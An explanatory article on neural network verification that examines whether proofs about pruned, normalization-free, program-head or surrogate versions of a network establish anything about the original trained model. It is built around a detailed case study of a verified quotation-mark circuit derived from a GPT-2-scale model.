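# What verified guarantees about a modified neural network establish about the original model

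## What a verifier proves and how networks get modified

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained network behaves on every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. Programs called verifiers search for these proofs, using many methods developed for checking hardware and conventional software. Verifiers can't handle most large networks, so researchers often modify a network first and then prove something about the modified version. Such a proof does not automatically apply to the original network.

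Suppose an engineer trains an image classifier and then prunes it, deleting the weights that seem to matter least and retraining the rest to recover lost accuracy. A verifier proves that, for each of a thousand test images, no change of up to one brightness level per pixel alters the pruned network's answer. Someone then writes in the release notes that "the model is verified". That is true if the company ships the pruned network, but it may be false if the company ships the original. The proof doesn't cover the deleted weights, which could make the original change its answer when one of those images is slightly altered.

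*Verification of Neural Networks* (Guidotti, Leofante and colleagues, 2020) proposes pruning during training so that existing verifiers can handle the result. *Pruning and Slicing Neural Networks using Formal Verification* (Lahav and Katz, 2021) adds the step that the engineer above left out. It uses a verifier to find neurons a network can do without, and proves the smaller network equivalent to the larger one, exactly or within a set tolerance. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) addresses the reverse problem, where a network is validated and then pruned before deployment, so the assurance applies to the large network but users get the small one.

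The *original model* is the trained network before modification. A *modified model* is any network made by changing the original model's weights, structure or arithmetic.

### The verification problem

A verifier treats a network as a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or the vectors that stand for words, and returns a list of scores, one for each possible answer. The highest score determines the network's answer. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines the verification problem for a given network as deciding whether any input that meets one condition produces an output that meets a second condition, which describes unsafe outputs. Such an input is a counterexample, and anyone can check it by running the network on it. A proof that none exists establishes that the safety property holds for every input that meets the first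 condition. A *guarantee* is a proved statement of this kind that names the network, the property and the set of inputs, which is called its *declared domain*.

The property that researchers study most is robustness, and the useful quantity there is the *margin*, the chosen answer's score minus the best competing score:

m(x) = f_y(x) − max_{j≠y} f_j(x)

If "cat" scores 4.1, "dog" 3.3 and "truck" 0.2, the margin is 0.8. Robustness requires the margin to stay above zero for every input in the set. *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) and *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) both express the condition this way. A verifier can establish robustness without knowing the exact scores by proving a positive lower limit on the margin.

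Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to get a verified guarantee. Suppose a neuron computes z = 2a − 3b + c and then applies the ReLU function, max(0, z), which keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose also that a ranges from 0.4 to 0.6, b ranges from 0.1 to 0.3, and c = −0.3. The smallest possible z is 0.8 − 0.9 − 0.3 = −0.4 and the largest is 1.2 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.6, so the neuron's output lies between 0 and 0.6. If c were 0.2, z would run from 0.1 to 1.1 and the ReLU would change nothing. If c were −1.3, z would run from −1.4 to −0.4 and the output would always be zero. In both cases the neuron is a linear function over the whole input set. The original case, c = −0.3, is harder to analyze because the range of z straddles zero, so the function bends somewhere inside the set. Repeating the calculation layer by layer gives limits on the network's final scores.

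These limits always hold, but they can be too loose to be useful. Suppose that neuron's output h feeds two scores, h + 0.2 for "cat" and h for "dog". Cat wins by 0.2 on every input, but interval arithmetic gives a range of 0.2 to 0.8 for cat and 0 to 0.6 for dog, and from those two ranges alone the margin might be as low as −0.4. The proof attempt fails even though the property is true. Liu and colleagues call such a result a false alarm, and the verifier should return "unknown".

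A *sound* verifier never declares a false property true, and a *complete* one can settle every question in its class, given enough time. Interval arithmetic is sound but incomplete. Some methods for ReLU networks are both sound and complete, including the one Wu, Isac and colleagues (2024) describe in *Marabou 2.0*. It splits a straddling neuron into two cases, z at or above zero and z below zero. Once every such neuron has a fixed case, only linear constraints remain, and standard solvers handle those exactly. Fifty straddling neurons allow up to 2⁵⁰ combinations of cases, about a million billion. A good verifier usually rules out most of them in bulk, but this is not guaranteed. Finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete, as Teuber and colleagues recount, which roughly means that no known method has a running time that stays manageable on the worst cases.

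A verifier may return "unknown" because of a limit in its proof technique rather than a flaw in the network. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gives an example from a language model of about 8,000 parameters that chose closing quotation marks and brackets. The verifier returned "unknown" at every perturbation size tried, because for 64 of the 128 inputs in each task the perturbation crossed a switching point in the network's normalization step, where the proof technique stopped working. Somani found no perturbation that changed an answer. Somani then trained a version without the normalization step, and the verifier proved it robust at all the same sizes, but that proof does not cover the original network.

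A verification method can also be sound on paper while the code that implements it is not. The field's annual competition awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives nothing for "unknown" and deducts 150 points for a wrong answer. Even so, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the organisers' report (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026), lists eight of the thirteen tools with at least one answer that was wrong or lacked its counterexample, including the winner, which had one. Some verifiers, including Marabou, can write out a certificate that a separate, simpler program checks.

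### Proofs and tests

A test runs the network on chosen inputs and checks the results. Projected gradient descent, the standard attack, repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that most reduces the margin, and it finds many failures that random sampling would miss. When it finds none, that is evidence that none exist, but the strength of the evidence is hard to quantify. One benchmark in the 2026 competition consists of networks with counterexamples deliberately hidden from this kind of attack, in order to expose verifiers that wrongly report the networks as safe.

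Hadad and colleagues studied circuits in image-recognition networks. A circuit is a subset of a network's components that is run while the rest are held fixed. They found that circuits that matched the full network on sampled points stopped matching it under tiny perturbations of those points.

When the set of inputs is finite and small, testing every member is a proof. Somani's two small tasks have 128 inputs each, so running all of them settles whether the answers are right. Robustness to continuous perturbations still needs a solver. For text, *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that the number of token sequences grows exponentially with their length, so checking them one by one becomes infeasible even for modest lengths. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens.

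### Why transformers are hard, and how far verifiers reach

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a vector. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds to it, and the running total is called the *residual stream*. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) write each block as two such additions. The attention layer adds information gathered from other tokens, and then the *MLP layer* (multi-layer perceptron) transforms each token's vector on its own and adds the result.

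An attention layer contains several *attention heads* that run in parallel. For each pair of tokens, a head multiplies a "query" vector from one by a "key" vector from the other to get a relevance score. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one, then uses them to take a weighted average of the tokens' "value" vectors. At several points in the network, layer normalization (LayerNorm) subtracts each vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation. At the end, a linear map called the *unembedding* turns the final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

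A plain ReLU network multiplies input-dependent quantities only by fixed weights. In attention, the query and the key both depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two unknowns. LayerNorm adds a square root and a division. Huang and colleagues point to these products and quotients as what sets transformers apart from simpler networks. Verifiers usually bound the product between two planes, and Liu and colleagues reproduce the standard pair. For two numbers that each range from −1 to 1, these planes give bounds of −1 and 1 when both numbers are 0, although the true product is 0. Every product in every attention head introduces this kind of slack, which accumulates with depth.

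Memory also limits verification. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, note that standard implementations need a network's weights and all the bounding coefficients to fit on a single accelerator chip. Cutting the network into pieces helps. Duong, Shriver and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, used this approach to verify nearly seven times as many problems as the best existing tools, on a set of seven networks and 140 specifications.

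The 2026 competition shows roughly what verifiers can currently handle. The best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The largest network entered was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The transformers entered as image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and each pixel could change by at most one brightness level. Parameter count alone is a slightly misleading guide to difficulty, since another benchmark included networks of up to 68 million parameters, some with transformer components, but let only five input numbers vary.

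Those small transformers also differed from the standard design. Their proposers gave them two or three layers and replaced layer normalization with batch normalization, which at run time only multiplies by and adds fixed numbers. The competition's object detector has a much smaller network in place of its original backbone. For a database-lookup benchmark, the proposers trained one larger network to replace a tree of networks joined by a switch that verifiers could not handle. Some of the field's benchmarks are therefore modified models, and the competition results apply to those modified versions.

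Ladner and Althoff say directly that full language models are still too large to verify, and their own proofs cover one layer at a time, over sets built from sampled activations. Huang and colleagues add that exact methods cannot yet process transformers the size of BERT, a language model from 2018. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) probably shows how far current methods reach. It certifies which token a first-layer head in GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, attends to most when every input vector shifts slightly. Of two heads that earlier research had assigned the same role, one provably kept its main target on all 60 prompts at a shift of 0.0005, while the other did so on only one prompt. Even shifts two to four times as large cover only 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest different token, so none of these certificates covers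 replacing one word with another. For deeper layers, the method relies on an error term estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, which is weaker than a proof.

### The kinds of modification

Given those limits, changing the network is often the only way to get a proof. *Pruning* removes weights or whole neurons, usually with some retraining afterwards, and leaves the verifier fewer cases to split. *Quantization* stores the network's numbers in fewer bits, such as 8-bit integers, mostly to save memory and power, and the rounding shifts the network's outputs. In an extreme case, one traffic-sign network in the 2026 competition had about a million parameters, each either +1 or −1.

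*Removing normalization* eliminates the LayerNorm steps, along with their roots and divisions, typically with further training so that the network adapts. Replacing part of the network with a program is a bigger change. In a *program head*, a fixed symbolic rule such as "attend to the most recent unmatched quotation mark" replaces the learned queries and keys that determine where an attention head attends. The position the rule selects is constant for any given prompt, so the product of two unknowns disappears.

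*Extracting a circuit* means keeping some of a network's components and removing the contribution of the others. This removal, called *ablation*, commonly sets a component's output to zero or to its average. The remaining components keep their trained weights, but the extracted network is smaller than the one that was trained.

A *surrogate* is a separate, simpler model that researchers fit to imitate the original or part of it, without changing the original. Ladner and Althoff study two kinds in language models. Sparse autoencoders reconstruct the residual stream, and transcoders reproduce what an MLP layer computes. Both use a small number of active features that people can label. Claims based on those features are primarily about the surrogate.

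A single model can undergo several of these changes. Somani's main result is a proof about a circuit for closing quotation marks in a model of GPT-2's size, obtained after normalization removal, program heads, circuit extraction and a final round of retraining. Somani describes the verified object as "a calibrated artifact, not the unmodified model".

The literature uses "calibrated" in three unrelated ways. In work on confidence scores, which Teuber and colleagues draw on, a network is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. In quantization, calibration means running sample inputs through the network to find the range of values that the low-bit numbers have to cover. Somani uses the term for retraining a few readout weights, the ones that carry a program head's output back into the residual stream,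 while every other parameter stays frozen. Below, "calibration" has Somani's meaning unless stated otherwise. This retraining changes the network's weights, so a calibrated network is another modified model.

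## A case in detail: a verified circuit built from a GPT-2-scale model

Somani's proof concerns a small task in which a prompt opens a quotation with a single or double quotation mark and the network has to choose the mark that closes it. Somani compares only the scores of those two tokens, which makes the answer a *projected decision*. Even if the network scored "the" above both marks, the answer would be whichever mark scored higher. The declared domain is a fixed list of 1,280 different prompts, and each mark is the right answer for half of them.

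Somani first tried to find the part of the trained network that does this job and verify it unchanged. Pruning produced small circuits that were nearly right, but the last one still got one of 512 unseen prompts wrong. At GPT-2's width, the products inside attention also made such circuits too hard to encode for a solver. Somani concludes that "we must build the object we can verify".

### The chain of models

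Five networks lie between an ordinary GPT-2 and the verified circuit, so "the original model" could mean several things.

| Network | What changes at this step | Perplexity on OpenWebText |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 baseline | Nothing: the standard design | 22.97 |
| Sparsemax/LeakyReLU model | New attention weighting and activation function, in a separate training run | 24.46 |
| Normalization-free model | No LayerNorm, after 5,000 more training steps | 24.67 |
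| Program-head model | Fixed rules control where two attention heads look | Not reported |
| Calibrated model | New readout weights in those two heads | 25.57 |

Perplexity measures how well a network predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 25 means the network is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the training loss, and the first three figures in the table come from Somani's reported losses of 3.1340, 3.1969 and 3.2056.

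The second network differs from the baseline in its attention and its activation function. Standard attention turns relevance scores into weights with softmax, which uses exponentials and gives every token at least a little weight. *Sparsemax* instead picks the valid set of weights closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1.0, 0.4 and −0.5, softmax gives weights of about 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, while sparsemax gives 0.8, 0.2 and exactly 0. *LeakyReLU*, which replaces GPT-2's smooth activation function, leaves positive numbers alone and multiplies negative ones by a constant. Both replacements are made of linear pieces, which makes them easier for a solver to handle. Nearly all the extra loss at this step comes from sparsemax. The two networks have the same training data and much the same design, but their weights come from different training runs, so nothing proved further down the chain is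 about the baseline's weights.

The third network has no LayerNorm. Somani went through the 25 LayerNorms one at a time, replacing the input-dependent division with division by a fixed number, and kept training so that the rest of the network could adapt. The last replacement came at step 3,400, which left 1,600 training steps for the network to adjust. Dividing by a constant is a linear operation, so Somani could merge each division into the weights of the next layer. Removing LayerNorm added 0.0087 to the loss. Perplexity on a second text collection, WikiText-103, improved from 57.19 to 52.51, but this is a single run, and Somani warns that the extra training may explain part of the improvement.

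None of the changes so far involve quotation marks. In the rest of this section, "the original" therefore means the normalization-free model, the last network before the task-specific edits.

### Replacing two heads with rules

Pruning had indicated that two attention heads were relevant to quotation marks, head 7.11 (head 11 in layer 7) and head 9.0. For each head, Somani searched for a short program that could replace the learned queries and keys using only the tokens and their positions. Somani accepted a program only if it led to exactly the right projected decisions on the declared domain.

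*Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis* (Hayes, Li and Andreas, 2026) also replaces attention heads with programs, but by a very different standard. Hayes, Li and Andreas chose programs by how closely each one matched a head's attention pattern, and found that programs could replace 30 to 40% of all heads before the model got worse at answering questions. The programs fitted a substantial fraction of heads poorly. Somani could not use an average score, which can stay good despite a few bad fits, because a guarantee about every prompt on a list fails if one prompt goes wrong. Meeting that requirement was hard enough with two heads.

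A program head is only partly symbolic. The rule sets which position the head attends to, but the head's readout is still learned. The readout consists of the value matrix W_V, which extracts information from the selected position, and the output matrix W_O, which writes that information into the residual stream. Training had tuned both matrices to work with the original learned attention weights. When Somani installed the programs and changed nothing else, the full network gave 23 wrong answers out of 1,280.

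### Why retraining the whole network failed

One repair is to train the whole network a little longer until all the answers are right. Somani calls this "healing" and tried it first on the model of about 8,000 parameters. The correct behaviour came back, and in one run the KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, was only 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. But the network had learned to produce the answers without the program, so removing the program did not change them. This could happen because training rewards correct outputs whichever components produce them, and the other components were free to change.

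Somani then added a penalty that made each replaced head individually important, but the mechanism moved to a later head. A stricter version worked for the small model. It suppressed the heads both singly and together, in the full network as well as in the circuit, and also replaced that later head with a program.

The approach did not work at GPT-2 scale. Two attempts of 10,000 steps each failed to reach exact agreement. Somani then fixed a bug in the training code and added a training signal from the full network, after which the trained network got every answer right at an acceptable perplexity. But deleting both programs at once still changed no decisions. The penalty had narrowed the margins without flipping any answer. A proof about those programs would therefore have described parts that the network did not need for the task.

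### Freezing everything else

To stop the rest of the network from learning, Somani froze every weight outside the two program heads and trained only the heads' readouts. Somani also computed a hash of the frozen weights before and after training. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any of the weights do, so the matching hashes let someone else check that the frozen weights stayed the same.

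This gives a guarantee about ablation that needs no solver. At a given position, a program head adds the following vector to the residual stream:

W_O W_V (a₁r₁ + a₂r₂ + … + aₙrₙ)

Here r₁ to rₙ are the vectors at the positions the head can see, and a₁ to aₙ are the attention weights set by the program. Ablating the head replaces the whole expression with zero, so it no longer matters what W_V and W_O contain. Every component before the first program head is frozen and gets the same input as before calibration. It therefore produces the same output. The ablated head adds zero in both cases, so the next component also gets the same input, and so on through to the final scores. If L denotes the operation of ablating both program heads, then for every input x:

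L(calibrated model)(x) = L(program-head model)(x)

Somani states this as an identity, so calibration cannot have created a new route that bypasses the programs. Such a route would still work with the program heads removed, and the two sides of the identity would differ.

The same argument extends the identity to the normalization-free model. The program-head model differs from it only in the attention weights of heads 7.11 and 9.0, and ablation removes those heads' contributions. So all three networks are identical once the two heads are ablated. This is the only proved connection between the calibrated model and the original, and it holds for any input, not just the 1,280 prompts. It doesn't establish that the two models agree when the heads are intact, and on ordinary text they evidently don't, since their perplexities differ.

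The identity does not rule out a bypass that existed before calibration. If the frozen weights already contained another way of closing quotations, calibration would leave it intact. The identity also does not limit what the retrained program heads do when they are active. Later layers are frozen, but they take these heads' output as input, so their own outputs can change.

Somani tried three sizes of calibration. The smallest trained only two numbers, one overall gain for each head. The next trained a separate gain for each channel of the head's output, and the largest trained the full matrices W_V and W_O. All three gave the right answer on all 1,280 prompts, both in the full network and in the circuit. The success of the two-number version suggests that the programs already attended to the right positions but their outputs were too strong or too weak. Somani kept the largest version because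 it had the lowest perplexity, 25.57, compared with 25.67 for the two-number version and 25.72 for the per-channel version. The limit fixed in advance was 28.62, about 16% above the normalization-free model's 24.67. Perplexity rose by a similar amount in all three versions, so most of the increase probably comes from the fixed rules themselves, since a head that follows a rule about quotation marks can't do whatever else it used to do in ordinary text.

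### What the original does without the two heads

To test whether retraining had created the bypass, Somani ablated heads 7.11 and 9.0 together in the untouched normalization-free model. The model still produced the right mark on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts, or 98.1%, so it already had a way of closing quotations that did not need either head. Inserting the programs without any training caused 23 errors, all of them among the 24 prompts that the model got wrong with both heads ablated.

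The calibrated model answers all 1,280 prompts correctly with both program heads active and, as the identity requires, the same 1,256 with both ablated. The two heads together therefore make the difference on exactly 24 prompts in the full calibrated network. The circuit depends much more on its program head, 7.11, because extraction zeroes the backup route along with everything else outside the circuit. Removing that head from the circuit leaves 640 correct answers, the same score as a network that always gives one answer.

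The original model may close quotations mainly through the backup route, with the two heads adding little, or mainly through the two heads, with other components taking over when those heads are removed. Transformers are known to do the second. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard example, a circuit in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with the right name. Three heads are mainly responsible for writing that name. Ablating all three lowers the margin between the two names by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight other heads compensate. Ablating the backups together with the main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

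Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring each component separately in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The backup's effect appears only after the main heads are removed, so their method compares how much a component matters before and after that removal. Somani's audit counts correct decisions after ablation, which establishes that the backup route exists and is nearly sufficient, but not whether the intact original uses it.

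A second ablation in the audit removed the whole circuit that Somani had selected at that stage, including the two heads. Only 710 answers stayed correct, not far above the 640 expected from guessing. The backup route must therefore depend on some of the other components in that circuit, but those components may not be specific to quotation marks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models and found that ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by about as much as ablating another task's circuit. The circuits shared most of their components, largely MLP layers that seem to matter for all tasks. Some of the fall to 710 may therefore come from general damage to the model. Somani reports one piece of evidence against this. An earlier, accidental ablation of the selected circuit lowered agreement on the quotation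 task to 93.75%, while perplexity stayed at 25.46. However, that drop is much smaller than the one to 710, so the two ablations probably differed in some way.

Head 9.0 was redundant even after calibration, since removing it alone changed no decision. Somani had planned to require that each program head be individually necessary, and openly dropped the requirement when head 9.0 failed it. The argument for the change is that calibration should not create a dependence that the frozen model never had. That seems reasonable, but dropping the requirement makes the final test of causal importance weaker than the planned one.

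### The circuit and its four properties

Somani then extracted a circuit from the calibrated model again, using all 1,280 prompts. Head 9.0 dropped out, and three connections, or edges, remained:

embedding → MLP 0 → program head 7.11 → scores

The first MLP layer processes each token's embedding. The program head reads that layer's output at the position its rule selects and adds its readout to the final state, which determines the two scores. Every other contribution is zero, including those from the other heads, the later MLP layers and the direct path from the embeddings to the scores.

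The proofs are about this circuit. For the full calibrated model, the evidence of correct answers on the same prompts comes from running it.

In the table below, D is the list of prompts, C is the circuit, and d(C, x) is the circuit's choice between the two marks on prompt x. P is a reference program that gives the right answer, and r(x) is the circuit's final state, just before the scores are computed.

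| Property | Exact statement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Projected functional equivalence | For every x in D, d(C, x) = P(x) | 1,280 of 1,280 |
| Task-relevant invariance | For every x and x′ in D that differ only in ways irrelevant to the task, d(C, x) = d(C, x′) | 1,280 of 1,280 |
| Edge necessity | For every edge e in C, there is some x in D on which deleting e changes the decision | 640 such prompts for each edge |
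| Final-state robustness | For every x in D and every shift η that changes no entry of r(x) by more than ε, the decision from r(x) + η is the same as from r(x) | Holds at ε = 0.01; smallest radius 0.01515 |

Equivalence and invariance must hold for every prompt on the list, but edge necessity requires only one prompt per edge, which Somani calls a witness. Each edge has 640 witnesses because the three edges form a single chain, and cutting it anywhere stops all information about the prompt from reaching the scores. The circuit then gives the same answer every time, so it is wrong on one whole class of 640 prompts. Any single-chain circuit that answers both classes correctly would pass the edge-necessity test. Equivalence also implies invariance, because the reference program gives the same answer to prompts that differ only in irrelevant ways.

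All four results depend on the choice to replace the missing components with zero. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out that a transformer component has no natural "off" value, so an experimenter has to choose a replacement. In its tests, circuits run alone preserved the network's prediction in 33% of cases when the replacement was zero, but in only 3% when it was each missing component's output on some other input. Zeroing removes components that work against the right answer, which can make a circuit look better than it is. The proofs still hold, because Somani's circuit is a well-defined network with zeros in it, but they would have to be redone for any other replacement.

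The shape of the circuit is also weak evidence about how the original works. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models on a simple copying task and found that circuits with different edges did the same computation. Even repeated searches under the same conditions gave different circuits. They advise against treating one extracted circuit as *the* mechanism, even in the unedited networks they studied. Somani notes that the verified circuit resembles a string-closing circuit from earlier work on transformers trained to have mostly zero weights, where an early MLP layer also detects the quotation mark and a later head copies its type. Somani claims only a structural similarity.

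Checking all four properties took 66.61 seconds. Because the program head removes the products of two unknowns, the verifier only has to compute the sign of each LeakyReLU input in exact fractions, after which the whole circuit reduces to arithmetic. Simplifying the circuit once took about 16 seconds, checking the individual prompts took about 51, and the solver's search time was too small to measure. An older encoding that kept every intermediate variable took about 494 seconds to build for one prompt, so at that rate all 1,280 prompts would have taken more than a week.

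### Robustness at the final state

Robustness is the only one of the four properties that covers infinitely many cases, and removing LayerNorm makes it easy to calculate. Without a final normalization, the score of each candidate token t is a linear function of the final state r:

score of t = u_t · r + b_t

Here u_t is a fixed list of weights for that token and b_t is a constant. Let y be the token the circuit chooses and t the other one. The margin is

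m = (u_y − u_t) · r + (b_y − b_t)

Now add a shift η to r. The constants stay the same, so the margin changes by (u_y − u_t) · η. If no entry of η can exceed ε in size, the worst shift moves every entry by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. Each entry then costs ε times the absolute value of the matching entry of u_y − u_t. The total loss is ε‖u_y − u_t‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ means the sum of absolute values. The decision survives every allowed shift exactly when the margin is larger than that loss, so the largest safe shift, called the certified radius, is

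ρ = m / ‖u_y − u_t‖₁

With more than two candidates, the radius is the smallest of these ratios over all the competitors.

In a small example, the final state has three entries instead of GPT-2's 768, r = (0.3, −0.2, 0.2), and the constants are zero. The weights are (0.7, −0.1, 0.2) for the single mark and (0.1, 0.4, 0.1) for the double mark. The single mark scores 0.27 and the double mark −0.03, so the margin is 0.30. The difference between the weight lists is (0.6, −0.5, 0.1), and the absolute values of its entries add up to 1.2, so the radius is 0.30/1.2 = 0.25. If every entry can move by up to 0.1, the margin falls to 0.18 at worst and the single mark still wins. If every entry can move by up to 0.25, the shift (−0.25, 0.25, −0.25) brings the margin to zero.

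The condition is exact, so it settles every case: either the margin is big enough or the worst shift is a counterexample. For Somani's circuit, the radius ranges from 0.01515 to 0.03640 over the 1,280 prompts, with a median of 0.02261, so every prompt passes at ε = 0.01, but more than half would fail at ε = 0.023. Since there are only two candidates, ‖u_y − u_t‖₁ is the same for every prompt, and each radius is that prompt's margin divided by this constant.

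This result covers shifts in the final state, the last vector before the scores, and does not establish robustness to changes in the prompt. A misspelled word or an extra space changes the tokens and may also change the position the program selects, so the final state could move by much more than 0.01. A claim about inputs would also require a proven limit on how far a given change to the prompt can move the final state, which Somani does not provide. The size of a 0.01 shift is also hard to judge. The fixed numbers that replaced LayerNorm reflect the typical spread of the values in the full network, and near the output they are about 0.30, which would make 0.01 a shift of roughly 3%. However, the circuit's final state contains one head's output and little else, so its scale may be different.

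### What Somani claims

Somani sorts the results into three lists. The verified list contains the four properties of the three-edge circuit on the 1,280 prompts, the ablation identity, and the exact agreement between the fast verification method and the older encoding on eight sample prompts.

Perplexity, running time and the full model's accuracy under ablation are listed as measured but not proved, so the figure of 1,256 is a count from running the network in ordinary computer arithmetic. The held-out tests of the earlier circuits and the small numerical gap between the exported circuit and the running code are also measurements. Perplexity is the only measure of general quality, and Somani did not test the calibrated model on a broad set of other tasks.

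The third list is of things Somani does not claim:

- that the original's own attention follows the program
- that the unmodified model contains a three-edge circuit for this task
- that the circuit is correct on prompts outside the list, where there is a known counterexample
- that the result extends to closing brackets at GPT-2 scale
- that the networks agree over the full vocabulary
- that any language model has been verified from end to end

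A reader who sees a headline about a verified GPT-2 circuit is most likely to assume the first two items. The backup route is a good reason for caution about both.

### Why not just run all 1,280 prompts?

There are only 1,280 prompts, so someone could run the circuit on each of them and look at the answers. Somani accepts that this is enough to compare the decisions, but argues that the framework adds witnesses for each edge, exact invariance relations, robustness to a continuous range of shifts, explicit counterexamples, and a chain of evidence that anyone can audit from the exported weights to the final arithmetic.

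Some of those additions are also finite checks. Finding the witnesses takes three more runs per prompt, each with one edge deleted, and checking invariance only requires comparing answers already computed. Robustness covers infinitely many shifts, but once the formula is known, checking it takes one margin per prompt and one constant. The main advantages over a careful script are therefore exact arithmetic and the audit trail. They matter because a script running in ordinary arithmetic would be a test, and rounding could in principle make its result wrong.

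The objection has more force when applied to the original. Running the normalization-free model on the 1,280 prompts would show directly which ones it gets right. Its final step is also linear, so the same formula would give a radius for each prompt without any program heads or calibration. Neither calculation would need the modified model. The modified model makes it possible to prove that three named edges are enough to do the task, in a circuit small enough to check in exact fractions, but that proof is about the mechanism, which the edits changed.

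## Verifying the trained model, a stand-in, or a model built for proof

Somani edited a network and then proved something about the edited version. A researcher can also prove something about the trained network without changing it, or about a surrogate fitted to it. This choice determines which model a company has to deploy for the proof to matter.

| Object of the proof | What the proof covers | What has to be deployed |
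|---|---|---|
| Trained network | The weights that training produced | That network, unchanged |
| Surrogate | A separate, simpler model that imitates the trained network | The surrogate, or the trained network if a further proof links the two |
| Constructed artefact | A modified model that someone built so that a verifier could prove a chosen property of it | The constructed artefact |

### Proofs about the trained network

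Post-hoc verification checks a trained network without changing its weights. Most verifiers work this way on small networks, and each proof usually covers only a small neighbourhood around one input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead proved lower bounds on a network's accuracy over all its possible inputs.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each had one attention head and no MLP layers or LayerNorm. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so it is feasible to measure a network's exact accuracy by running it on all of them, which takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations. The networks' accuracy averaged 99.92%.

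To find shorter proofs, Gross and colleagues worked out how the networks do the task. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies whatever it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, they could prove that a network gets an input right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, those with at most three different numbers. Checking only those inputs takes about 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than checking every input, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. A proof that relies on more of the explanation takes about 2²¹ operations, but the proved accuracy drops to 70.2%.

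The explanation doesn't cover everything the networks do, so Gross and colleagues assume the unexplained parts take their worst possible values. Suppose the explained part of a network gives a margin of 3, and the rest can add or subtract at most 1. Setting the rest to zero, as Somani did outside the circuit, gives a margin of 3, but only in a modified network. Assuming the worst gives a margin of at least 2 in the trained network.

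For the same reason, a wrong explanation can't lead to a false result. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the weights and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A bad explanation makes the bound looser, so researchers can use the bound to grade explanations.

Worst-case assumptions also make the method hard to scale. A single pattern captures almost all of one important matrix product in these networks. But when Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and assumed the errors combined in the worst way, the error limit was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the accuracy bound useless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in practice.

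Zhang and colleagues face a similar gap between real and provable errors. For deeper layers, they could have replaced the sampled error term with a fully proved limit, but in a four-layer test network the proved limit was at least 75 times the sampled estimate.

### Surrogates and the two-link argument

Somani also tested a method that leaves the network unchanged. The circuit to be explained is the teacher, C. A small ReLU network, S, imitates it and is simple enough for a solver to handle. A short symbolic program, P, is the proposed explanation. The argument needs two links:

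- Teacher link: for every x in D, d(S, x) = d(C, x)
- Program link: for every x in D, P(x) = d(S, x)

As before, D is the declared domain and d is the projected decision. If both links hold, then P(x) = d(C, x) for every x in D, so the program exactly describes the circuit's decisions on that domain.

The argument fails if either link is checked only on a sample of inputs. Suppose D has a million inputs and a solver proves the program link on all of them, but someone checks the teacher link on only 300 random inputs and finds no disagreement. At 95% confidence, this shows that the surrogate and the circuit disagree on less than about 1% of inputs, which could still be almost 10,000. The solver's proof can't rule out these disagreements because it doesn't involve the circuit.

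Somani's quotation-mark test shows that testing a program only on samples can miss a disagreement with the surrogate. The proposed program agreed with all the examples used to fit or select it. A solver then searched the whole bounded domain and found that the program and the surrogate differed on [2, 0, 2], which stands for an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The teacher and the surrogate both chose the single quotation mark, while the program chose the double.

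The program was claimed to describe the circuit, but it doesn't on this input. Its answer does look right for the task, because the only quotation mark in the input is a double one. Somani notes that the counterexample rules out only the family of program templates searched, which included counters, toggles and small state machines. Some other program might still describe the circuit.

In a second test, on a bracket-counting task, the program again agreed with 100% of the fitting examples, but this time the solver proved that the program matched the surrogate throughout the bounded domain. The perfect score on the fitting examples therefore did not distinguish the correct explanation from the incorrect one.

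The main attraction of this method is that a company can keep using the original network. Somani still considers it weaker than building the program into the model, because the proof is about the surrogate or a finite table of the teacher's answers, not the neural computation.

### Are findings about a surrogate findings about the model?

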